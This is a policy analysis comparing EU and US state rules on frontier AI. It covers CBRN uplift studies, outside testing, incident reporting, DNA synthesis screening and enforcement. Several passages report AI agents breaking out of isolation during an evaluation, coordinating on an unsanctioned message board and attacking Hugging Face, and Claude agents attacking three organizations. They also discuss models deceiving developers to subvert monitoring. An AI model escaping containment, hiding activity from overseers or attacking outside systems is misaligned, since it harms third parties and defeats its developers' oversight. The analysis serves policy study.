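Any threshold for weapons assistance requires a way to measure that assistance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to do so for a frontier model before its release. The team, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 people with limited knowledge of the relevant science. Each received a fictional attacker's profile, a target and a budget, and wrote a plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario.

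The researchers divided participants into three groups. One had only public tools such as internet search, and another had the model from the start. The third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people write a new plan and how much it helped them improve an existing one. Experts who did not know which participants had used the model then scored the plans for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

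The researchers counted the uplift as material only if the model raised at least one score by at least 10 percent of its range, or 10 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. The difference also had to be statistically significant, and both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones.

| Domain | Conversations with the model rated expert level or better | Material uplift |
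|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The researchers had set a cut-off of 10 percent for expert-level conversations, and the model exceeded it in all four domains. A company whose framework used only that measure would have had to treat every domain as dangerous, while one that used only material uplift would have worried only about radiological weapons. The researchers also relied on judgment to choose the cut-off, after discussion with experts, and the biological result would not have exceeded a cut-off of 20 percent.

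In at least one domain, the model changed scores in opposite directions for new and revised plans, so studying only one kind of help could have been misleading. In the chemical domain, the model's help with the operational side of revised plans came close to the threshold, but the researchers found no uplift on the technical side.

A release rule based on statistical significance also makes a company more likely to clear its model if it recruits fewer people, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. An earlier study by the research organization RAND, which Gupta and colleagues discuss, used 15 teams and models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference in the quality of biological attack plans. The models may have given no help, or too little for a study of 15 teams to detect. The Code's safety margin should prevent companies from treating this uncertainty as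 evidence of safety, but the state laws have no equivalent.

The 2026 study also tested a narrower range of risks than the laws cover. Its chemical, biological and radiological scenarios set a target of 100 or more casualties, whereas the state definitions start at 51. It excluded trained scientists, although the Code also covers help that makes an expert's attack worse. The comparison group used public tools such as a search engine, so the study doesn't show how much the model added to what older chatbots could already provide. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores reflect expert opinion about what would have happened.

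After the radiological result, the developers trained the model further to resist such requests and updated its content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they tested it again. This is roughly the sequence the Code requires, and it shows that a threshold can lead a company to fix a problem even when the measurement is imperfect.

A law that simply banned models giving "material uplift" would let developers decide who took part in the uplift study, what tools the comparison group had and how large a difference counted. Under the Code, the AI Office would receive the study's methods, results and sample outputs, and could question those choices. In California, the developer would only have to publish a summary, and a summary that reported "no material uplift found" could describe a study of 527 people or one of 15.

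## Outside testing and incident reports

The EU's Code of Practice usually requires independent experts to test a covered model for catastrophic risk before release, but none of the three American state laws does. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but only of the developer's compliance, not of the model. Government institutes in the UK and the US test frontier models only with the developers' consent. The EU and the states also require reports of different incidents on different timetables. An intrusion by AI agents in July 2026 probably had to be reported in Europe, but perhaps not in California.

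### External evaluators under the Code

A company that has spent heavily on a model has an interest in passing its own tests. Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's safety chapter therefore requires signatories to have outside evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model for systemic risks.

The evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or for management, and the company must not control their conclusions. The Code doesn't expressly forbid the company from paying them, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet this requirement. Evaluators also need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models, and good information security. For biological weapons, this requires people who understand both pathogens and how to draw out a language model's full capabilities.

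The company must give outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. It may not store or analyze the inputs and outputs of their test runs without their express permission. Otherwise, it might train the next version of the model to answer the evaluators' questions safely without changing the underlying ability.

The exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model can lapse. If the reference model loses its status as safe, the company has six months to find another reference model or do the work the exemption let it skip.

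A company can also go without outside evaluators if it looks for them early and fails to appoint any who are qualified. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, but it makes that decision itself. A call that offered poor terms might attract nobody, so the AI Office would need to examine the terms of the call as well as its length.

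The requirement was contentious even with these exceptions. The AI Act lets providers evaluate their models internally or externally, and CSIS reports that companies objected to the Code for going further. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The Code does go further than the Act's wording, but companies were free not to sign it.

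### Audits in Illinois

Illinois law requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an audit of the developer's compliance with the act and of its internal controls.

The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, which predates the version the governor signed, limits the audit to the section on safety frameworks. Under that wording, auditors would check whether the developer published its framework, followed it and summarized its risk assessments honestly, but would not directly audit compliance with the separate section on incident reporting.

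If a developer promises in its framework to run only a short multiple-choice test for biological weapons risk, the auditor would check that the developer ran the test and reported the result accurately. The auditor could then find that the developer had complied, even if biologists would consider the test useless. An evaluator working under the Code would have to test the model again with better methods.

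However, an audit can reveal problems that a model evaluation would miss. The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the framework. For example, an auditor might discover that a manager had overruled the safety team's objection to a release, in breach of the framework.

The engrossed text has fairly strong rules on auditor independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted copies of the documents the developer publishes and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. These limits make sense for details of weapons tests, but they could make it harder for an auditor to support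 an unfavorable finding.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send a redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer's duty to have a framework also begins in 2028, so the first audits will examine frameworks that Illinois law has required for less than a year.

### Optional evaluation in California and New York

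California and New York require large developers only to disclose outside evaluators' involvement, so a developer that used none can report that it used none. Disclosure may still embarrass a company whose competitors all use outside evaluators, but it has little effect if no competitor does.

The New York and California legislatures both considered requiring outside evaluations. According to CSIS, the first version of New York's RAISE bill contained such a requirement, which legislators removed after fierce opposition. California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the bill reached Governor Newsom, even though the expert report he had commissioned proposed third-party evaluations.

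No American state requires outside testing of a model's capabilities. Illinois's auditors do not have to evaluate them, so CSIS slightly overstates the Illinois requirement when it describes the state as having kept the same obligation that the other two states dropped.

### Government testing

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both originally called AI safety institutes, partly fill this gap. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons that a private evaluator may lack, and they don't depend on developers for their income.

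According to CSIS, CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, as well as earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta is not among the five. The tests cover the models' capabilities and their implications for national security.

After the Mythos episode, the White House considered reviewing models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of an order under which powerful models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". In June, Trump instead set up a voluntary framework. A company can still release a model without offering it for testing, and taking part does not commit a company to wait for the government's approval.

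The US government can also restrict a model through export controls. On 12 June it used them to block people who are not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. CSIS doesn't connect that directive to any CAISI test result. The directive shows that officials have some power over a model they consider dangerous, but not that a bad test result will lead them to use that power.

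The chairs of the EU's safety chapter remarked in 2025 that the British institute is good at recruiting experts but has no regulation to enforce. Its testers can find problems, such as the unsanctioned actions by AI agents they described in July 2026, and can warn the developer, ministers and the public. They cannot order a company to withdraw a model.

Schwab and colleagues found that governments had given almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample the power to act on their findings. The European AI Office is the clear exception, because the Commission can respond to its findings by requesting that a model be restricted or recalled. CAISI's voluntary agreements, which the study did not cover, also give it no power to act on its findings.

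One argument for keeping testing separate from enforcement is that a company may share an unreleased model more readily with scientists who cannot punish it. Another is that an early warning to a cooperative developer may do more good than a legal order months later. But the arrangement fails if the developer disagrees with the warning or stops cooperating, which is when outside testing matters most.

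The AI Office also needs enough staff to use its powers. When the Code appeared in July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs of its safety chapter wanted the Office's AI safety unit expanded to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They praised the existing staff but warned that constant deadlines left nobody assigned to follow developments at the frontier. An understaffed office may have to accept a company's assessment because its staff lack the time to challenge it.

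### What triggers a report, and how fast

Incident reports are meant to alert officials to dangers not found in earlier testing. The EU's Code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. The states list fewer reporting triggers, and each sets a single deadline except for emergencies.

| Rule | Recipient | Deadline | Start of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
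| SB 53 | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| SB 315, from 2027 | Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | The developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |

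In all three states, if a reportable incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Some published comparisons of these deadlines are wrong. CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day deadline, but the bill's text and Levi and colleagues' account of the signed act both give 72 hours. Freshfields concludes that California and the EU have similar timing, but it used the EU rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. General-purpose models fall under a separate duty, and the Code supplies the graded deadlines for it.

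The Code's deadlines apply even if the company only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model directly or indirectly led to the harm. The initial report covers matters such as the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days after that.

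The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any one of four events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- harm results from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

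New York and Illinois use the same triggers. Gluck's summary adds loss of property to the entry on loss of control, but the California statute requires death or bodily injury. If a model escaped and destroyed a company's files without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report it under that entry.

### The mismatch between California and the EU

Gomez and colleagues (2026), whose work Schwab and colleagues summarize, compared SB 53 with the AI Act and found that the two laws use different categories of harm. "Catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterparts in the EU rules. Each law covers some events that the other omits, so a company can't assume that a reporting system built around the stricter law satisfies both.

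The table shows how the rules apply to five hypothetical events, assuming that the model and its developer are covered and that the Code applies in the EU.

| Event | Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Hackers use a model to steal a hospital's patient records | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious | No report, unless the harm is catastrophic |
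| A man dies after following a chatbot's dangerous advice | Report within 10 days if the model's involvement led to the death | No report |
| During ordinary internal work, a model hides its actions from the developer's monitoring | No report, unless it amounts to a serious breach or causes another listed harm | Report if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Police arrest a man before he can release a pathogen he made with a model's help | Probably no report | No report |

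The state laws' most surprising omission is that they do not require a developer to report stolen model weights until someone is hurt. Stolen weights may let criminals run a model without any of the developer's safeguards, and the danger begins as soon as they have a copy. SB 53's separate whistleblower chapter defines incidents slightly more broadly, to include weight theft that damages property, but developers do not have to report incidents that meet only that definition.

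The state laws cover deception by models better than the Code does, because the Code's deadlines for reporting incidents all depend on a breach or some other listed harm. A model that disables its developer's monitoring might cause no harm for months, and officials would want to know before it causes any.

The pathogen case is a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Gomez and colleagues found no duty in either regime to report near misses. The Code asks for near-miss data only in reports on serious incidents, where a company must include patterns it can reasonably connect to the incident. The initial report need not include this information, so officials may not learn about earlier near misses until weeks after the incident.

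California's deception trigger and the Code's rule on stolen weights both cover events that have not yet hurt anyone. They are useful exceptions to what Gomez and colleagues found, but neither would cover most failed attempts to misuse a model. Aviation investigators learn a great deal from near collisions. Near misses could be even more valuable for catastrophic AI risk, where there will hopefully be few disasters to study.

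Gomez and colleagues also found no provision for combining related incidents that each fall below a threshold. If a group used one model to carry out five chemical attacks that each killed twenty people, the company would have to report the deaths in the EU, and the AI Office could connect the attacks itself. In California, the company might never have to report the attacks, because no single attack reaches the casualty threshold and nobody has lost control of the model. The rules also give companies and officials no way to escalate a report on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible.

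Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps across the jurisdictions they studied, and infer that such gaps are not limited to governments without a frontier developer. The two studies may not be fully independent, since Schwab and colleagues thank a Francesca Gomez for helping to design their codebook. But anyone can confirm the omissions in the California statute and the Code by reading the texts.

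Employees may tell officials about near misses that the company does not have to report. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Employees outside that group have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois has similar protections, but Gluck notes that New York's act has none.

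### The Hugging Face intrusion

These rules had a difficult test in July 2026, when some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

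METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, investigated afterward. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

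The AI Act and SB 53 were in force at the time. The New York and Illinois laws were not, and the federal framework of June 2026 was voluntary.

OpenAI probably had to report the incident in the EU. The Code expressly counts cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI's finding that its agents were the likely attackers would meet the Code's standard of reasonable suspicion. If OpenAI first learned of their involvement on 20 July, the Code's deadline was 25 July. The Act requires even providers that don't follow the Code to report serious incidents without undue delay.

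If the model was not yet on the market, OpenAI could have relied on the Act's exclusion for research models, but the Code's reporting commitment covers a model's entire lifecycle, including development. OpenAI would have had difficulty disputing that the breach was "serious", because it involved hundreds of agents attacking another company.

California is a closer case, even assuming the agents ran on a model above the state's compute threshold. The entries on stolen weights and loss of control do not apply because the attack is not known to have injured anyone. The definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks, but there is no evidence that this one caused more than $1 billion in property damage.

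The remaining category is deception. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed this evaluation to test hacking, so the exclusion might not apply. An attorney general could argue that the agents' secret coordination subverted OpenAI's controls and showed a materially increased risk of a catastrophic attack. OpenAI could reply that agents can break out of isolation without deceiving anyone. The outcome would depend largely on whether the agents had tried to hide the message board from OpenAI's staff. If they had, and the other conditions were met, the report was due by 4 August.

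If New York's and Illinois's laws had been in force, their shorter deadline would have moved that date to 23 July. It would still have been unclear whether the intrusion was reportable, because those laws have the same reporting triggers as California's.

The public learned about the attack from the companies and outside researchers. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published reports on 26 August (Fortune, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). None of the laws then in force required an outside investigation like METR's.

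The public has no routine way to check whether OpenAI also met its legal duty to report the attack to the authorities. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized, combined information each year, beginning in January 2027. Reports under the Code are subject to the AI Act's confidentiality rules. Secrecy is reasonable while a vulnerability remains open, but the companies had already published detailed accounts of this attack.

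## Rules on DNA synthesis and other measures outside the model

A language model can explain how to build a virus, but someone still has to obtain the genetic material. Executive Order 14110 therefore addressed biological weapons partly through the companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA. After the order ended, the White House issued a stricter screening policy in November 2026. It applies only to people and institutions that receive federal research money.

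### Section 4.4 of Executive Order 14110

Section 4.4 commissioned two studies. For one, the Department of Homeland Security had to assess how AI might increase CBRN threats, as CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* explains. Its report to the president had to identify the types of model that posed the greatest risks and recommend regulation, oversight and possible requirements for safety evaluations. The recommendations would not bind developers unless the government acted on them.

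The other study, which the Department of Defense was to arrange with the National Academies, was about how AI could worsen or reduce biological risks. CSET points out that the US government owns or helps fund many biological databases, including some of the largest collections of DNA sequences and protein structures. Officials could therefore limit what a biological model learns by controlling access to the data, without regulating the model's developer. This would differ from the order's lower compute threshold for biological models.

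The Homeland Security study covered all four kinds of weapon, but the section's main practical measure applied only to biology. The section called for a framework under which suppliers would screen orders for synthetic nucleic acids such as DNA and RNA.

### How a supplier screens an order

Screening began before 2023. Scientists synthesized poliovirus in 2002, and private groups wrote screening software for suppliers a few years later (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Many suppliers have used such software voluntarily.

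ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* gives the example of a researcher who wants to make a protein from the smallpox virus. The genetic sequence is already public, so the researcher could copy it and send it to a supplier as text. The supplier then:

1. compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins
2. investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use if the software finds a sequence of concern
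3. fulfills, delays or refuses the order

A supplier does not automatically refuse an order that matches a sequence of concern, because vaccine researchers also need genes from dangerous viruses. The supplier has to judge whether the customer has a good reason to want the sequence. Under guidance from the US health department, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, anyone who later passes on such a sequence should also verify that the recipient is legitimate and keep a record of the transfer.

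Screening works best against a buyer who wants a known pathogen and can't make the DNA without help, and is weaker against unfamiliar designs. AI tools can change a protein's sequence while preserving its function, so software that looks for resemblance to known threats may miss the new version. A study in *Science* in October 2025 found that some redesigned sequences could get past suppliers' software in computer-based tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared. Suppliers will need to keep updating their software as design tools improve.

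US officials had planned for this problem. From 13 October 2026, suppliers following the federal standard were to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble an entry on a government list. Screening for function is much harder to program than comparing sequences with known genes. Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the promised guidance eleven days before the change.

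### A condition on research funding

The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, April 2024) relied on customers, rather than a direct order, to get suppliers to screen. It gave federal agencies 180 days to require researchers they fund to buy only from suppliers that followed its practices. A supplier that refused could still operate legally, but it would lose the business of federally funded laboratories.

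The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024) told researchers to buy from suppliers that "self-attest" to following the framework. A laboratory could meet its obligation by finding a supplier's statement that it complied, even if nobody had tested the supplier's software.

The condition was due to begin on 26 October 2024. The center's later guide, *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, gives the start date as 26 April 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked the order behind the framework. On 5 May, he signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research. As quoted in Rutgers' *Nucleic Acids*, the new order gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework and called for "verifiable" screening.

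In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, welcomed the stronger screening requirements but warned that other parts of the order threatened research that protects people from disease. NTI also wanted the new framework to give suppliers incentives to comply.

The administration repeated the commitment in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan's biosecurity section, quoted in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, would require every institution that receives federal research funding to use suppliers and synthesis tools with robust screening and customer checks. It also called for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The plan therefore included DNA orders in AI policy, although the duties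 would fall on laboratories and their suppliers.

The 90-day deadline passed in August 2025 without a new framework. Accounts differ on whether the old one still applied during the delay. ChinaTalk writes that the administration "nixed" it, while Ram treated its October 2026 deadline as still in effect. The passage Rutgers quotes from the May order calls for the framework to be revised or replaced but does not cancel it, so Ram's reading seems better. Even so, suppliers had little reason to invest in meeting a standard that the government had promised to change.

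### The policy of November 2026

The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how the policy changes the earlier system.

| Subject | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Recipients and subrecipients of federal life sciences funding |
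| Proof that a supplier complies | The supplier's own statement | Certification, including use of a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Length of sequence | Comparison in stretches of 200 nucleotides at first | Every order of at least 50 nucleotides |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on sales | Machines must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorized |
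| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners report flagged orders, and suppliers report unresolved concerns |

The figure of 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, comes from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*. The newer policy covers much shorter orders.

The policy also requires suppliers to keep records for at least eight years, which could help investigators trace material after an attack. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers and screeners by trying to get past their controls. Violators can immediately lose federal funding and be ineligible for it for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, so universities have a strong incentive to control which suppliers their laboratories use.

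*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, says the policy makes a voluntary practice mandatory for the first time. That overlooks the purchasing condition in the 2024 framework. The larger advance is checking suppliers' claims, which Drew Endy of Stanford University calls real progress in the same article.

The new rules will not take full effect until October 2027. Endy doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much work so quickly. NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding. A future administration could also revise the policy without going to Congress.

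### Buyers without federal money

Privately funded biotechnology start-ups and individuals can still buy DNA from uncertified suppliers. The policy encourages suppliers to screen all orders, but NTI found no mechanism to enforce this. Some suppliers will probably screen everyone because that is simpler than separating out federally funded customers, but those with only private customers have less reason to pay for screening.

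In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA synthesis company, argues that suppliers that don't screen orders undercut those that do. Screening costs money, delays orders and occasionally means turning away a customer, who may then go to a competitor that doesn't screen. Gammack therefore asks Congress to regulate his industry. He has a commercial interest in imposing the same costs on his competitors, but here it coincides with the public interest.

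ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) similarly argued for clearer legal authority over all suppliers and benchtop machines. Senator Tom Cotton's S. 3741, introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants lawmakers to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

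The proposal has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a June 2026 letter calling for mandatory screening, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports. The major synthesis companies that would bear the costs have endorsed legislation too. The AI executives, however, were asking Congress to regulate mainly other companies. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* explains that screening duties fall on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on AI developers. The executives' support is therefore weak evidence of how much regulation they would accept for themselves.

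### British guidance and the EU proposal

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses the American rules alongside initiatives in the UK, the EU and New Zealand. The UK's screening guidance lacks the force of a statute. The proposed EU Biotech Act includes biosecurity provisions, which create no duties until the EU adopts the act. If adopted, the act could bind suppliers regardless of who paid for an order, which would avoid the main weakness of the American funding condition.

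American rules may still influence foreign suppliers. Hopkins suggests that requirements for access to the US market could spread screening through economic incentives, without a treaty. A foreign company that wanted to sell to federally funded American laboratories would have to meet the US standard, and might then apply it to all its customers. The standard would have less effect on a company that sold only in its own country.

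The main AI instruments contain nothing comparable. The EU AI Act, the three state laws, the G7 code and the Seoul company pledge all concern AI developers, and none requires DNA suppliers to check orders. The Bletchley Declaration mentions biotechnology but proposes no controls on biological materials. The Seoul ministers came closest by citing UN Security Council Resolution 1540 on weapons and non-state actors, but they did not mention DNA synthesis.

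AI regulation and DNA synthesis rules can still affect each other. A developer following the EU's Code of Practice might judge a biological attack less likely because the attacker would need DNA from a supplier that screens orders. The AI Office would then have to assess whether suppliers, which the developer doesn't control, do screen orders, especially in countries where screening isn't mandatory.

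### The case for a control on materials

Screening applies to an order whether the customer got the sequence from a chatbot, a specialized biological model or a journal. A supplier can therefore refuse a dangerous order even if the model that helped to write it is too small for the state laws to cover or a user has removed its safeguards.

DNA synthesis screening is especially useful where developers are hard to regulate. ChinaTalk makes this point about China, where more developers release their models openly, and proposes adding screening to the US–China talks on AI. Neither government would have to reveal much about its models to agree.

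It is less clear how much screening will reduce the danger from AI in particular. Someone who receives DNA still has to turn it into a working pathogen, and language models have not always helped much with that. An analysis by SecureBio and RAND of transcripts from a 2025 laboratory study of novices found that models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Newer models may do better. If they do, a lack of knowledge will stop fewer people, and limiting access to materials will become more important.

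### Gaps in the control

A determined buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, so a purely American screening system would miss much of the market. The funder Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants 90 percent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

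Even if the industry met both targets, some suppliers would let a dangerous order through. Monrad and colleagues therefore want companies and governments to avoid disclosing which suppliers are weak. Secrecy could deter an attacker who feared that a failed order would prompt a police investigation, but it would also make it harder for honest customers and outside researchers to judge whether screening works.

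According to 王, Kevin Esvelt of MIT raises another problem. The US policy covers orders of 50 nucleotides or more, so an attacker might split a sequence into shorter orders from different companies, and no single company would see the whole design. Assembling the pieces takes skill, so this weakness is more serious against trained scientists than against novices.

Benchtop synthesizers let a laboratory print DNA without placing an order. The new policy requires machines to check each job with a verified screener, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes in the same article that the policy covers only new machines. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones but does not require it, so many unscreened machines may remain in use for years.

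Gronvall also points out that scientists can modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. An attacker might alter an existing microbe or steal a dangerous sample, so a DNA supplier would have no order to examine. She calls for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against an outbreak from any source, including a natural one.

Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons need different controls, such as restrictions on precursor chemicals, licenses for radioactive sources and safeguards on nuclear material. DNA screening would not address the radiological uplift that Gupta and colleagues found.

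## Penalties, repeal and federal override

A university that breaks the new policy on DNA orders can lose its federal research money at once. Developers of frontier models face slower and less certain consequences. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, but by early December 2026 it had only sent requests for information. Penalties under American state laws are much smaller, and Congress may override those laws.

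### The Commission's powers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a case might start with a request for information from the AI Office, which may evaluate the model itself if the answers are inadequate. The Office can then require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A business that builds products on someone else's model can prompt an inquiry by filing a complaint.

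Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion.

The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, include breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading answers, and failing to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested. The Commission could therefore fine a provider just for ignoring a request to withdraw a dangerous model. Article 55 also makes risk assessment a duty, so the Commission could penalize a careless assessment of biological risk even if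 nobody had been harmed.

The extra time for older models runs until 2 August 2027, according to EUbusiness. It is hard to justify on grounds of risk, since an old model with weak safeguards may be more dangerous than a new one. However, it spares companies from reconstructing records of work they finished before the rules applied.

### The first requests and the escaped agents

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. On 26 August, Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which must be too late, since Borak had already reported them. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

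Many of the companies that the AI Office contacted may not have received questions about catastrophic risk. According to Mondaq, the office sent questions about safety, security and outside evaluation to developers of some of the most advanced models. It wrote separately to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and asked them mainly about copyright.

In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that had left their testing environments and attacked other organizations. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model attacked three organizations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson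 confirmed only the requests and said officials were assessing the replies.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies the main legal question as whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. Some lawyers believe it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules do not apply during testing. The official argues that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

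That reading is strained. A break-in affects the company that suffers it, but a developer places a model on the market by offering it to customers. Bloomberg's sources suggest a stronger argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This fits the Commission's view that the duty to assess systemic risk begins with the main training run. If some of the agents ran on models that were already on sale, the developer would also find it much harder to invoke the exclusion for research models.

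OpenAI could also argue that a fine for conduct in July would be retroactive, because the attack on Hugging Face that month took place about three weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The Commission could reply that weak safeguards, or a missing incident report, were still a breach in August.

A fine would also have a political downside. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal probes could increase tensions.

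### Enforcement by the states

California, New York and Illinois rely on their attorneys general for enforcement. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or that misleads the public about catastrophic risk. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. New York's limit is also $1 million for a first violation, but rises to $3 million for later ones.

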